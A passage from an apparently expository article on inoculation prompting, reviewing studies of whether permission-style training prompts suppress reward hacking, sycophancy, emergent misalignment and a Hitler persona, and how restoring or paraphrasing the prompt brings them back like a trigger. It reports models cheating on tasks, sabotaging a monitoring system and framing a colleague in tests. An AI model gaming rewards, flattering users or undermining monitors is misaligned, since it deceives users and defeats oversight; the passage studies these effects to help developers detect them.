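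How specific the prompt must be may also depend on the kind of training. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen notes that general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while he, Wichers and their co-authors needed quite specific ones when training on fixed examples. To write a specific prompt, the developer must know in advance how the model will misbehave.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with open models. Their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. They also trained one small model, Olmo 7B, with six versions of the prompt, including requests to cheat and instructions not to. It learned to cheat with all six, and soonest when asked to. On two tests, which involved disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour,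 the opposite of what Anthropic's result would suggest. This is weak evidence because each prompt had only one run, but it doesn't support expecting permission to work as well on other models.

Results were more encouraging in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, where strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2 or 0.3% in three models. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back.

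### How easily the fault returns

In other experiments, restoring the prompt brought the unwanted behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in a format it had seen in training. The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. This worked in nine of ten training runs, and most of those models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when the sentence was absent. When they restored the sentence, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

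Other sentences also triggered the behaviour, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of sentences triggered it.

The risk may be lower when a model learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With the same prompt in place, they then asked questions unrelated to trivia. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. When it had written them itself, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt had no effect. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way, so developers can't rely on this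 method to lower the risk.

For sycophancy, the little direct evidence is more reassuring. When Wichers and colleagues asked their inoculated model to treat the user's answer as correct, it was no more sycophantic than a model trained without inoculation. Two of the six models in their study became more willing to misbehave on request, but neither was the sycophancy model. Tan and colleagues found that suppressed traits were fairly easy to bring back. The title of their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, originally included the phrase "can suppress", which became "can reduce trait expression" in the ICLR 2026 version.

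Researchers have tried to make the trigger harder to hit:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a variant called stratified inoculation. In 36 comparisons using prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, the variant always showed less of it on average than standard inoculation, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.
- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the plain-English description with a made-up token that users are unlikely to type. After stratified inoculation, typing the English description produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time. With the made-up token, the rate was at most 8%. However, the method failed on the greatest-common-divisor task, and one model lost part of a trait that the researchers wanted to keep.

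### When a fault becomes a request

Inoculation can turn a fault into something much like a setting that is off by default. This is an improvement for the many people who never ask for flattery, but people can still trigger the behaviour without meaning to.

A rubric weight doesn't carry this risk, because neither the weight nor any phrase connected with it appears in the model's input. But a developer can change the weight's sign as easily as its size, so a company that found flattery profitable could reward it by changing a minus to a plus. An auditor could find that decision recorded in the rubric if the company disclosed its weights.

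Inoculation could let ordinary text around a conversation trigger the behavior that training was meant to remove. Suppose a developer inoculates a model against sycophancy with a prompt about supporting the user's ideas. The model might become sycophantic again if a warmth setting later adds a similar sentence to the system prompt, or if a user saves an instruction to be supportive. None of these studies tested inoculation together with such settings or instructions, but the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues make this effect plausible.

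A developer can check for it by repeating the rating test from Gaebler and colleagues with the exact text that each setting and personality adds. The test should also include instructions such as "don't just agree with me", because a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that suppressed behaviour returned most under prompts whose internal representation in the model was closest to that of the inoculation prompt. A developer could rank thousands of real system prompts and saved instructions by this similarity, then test the closest ones before release.
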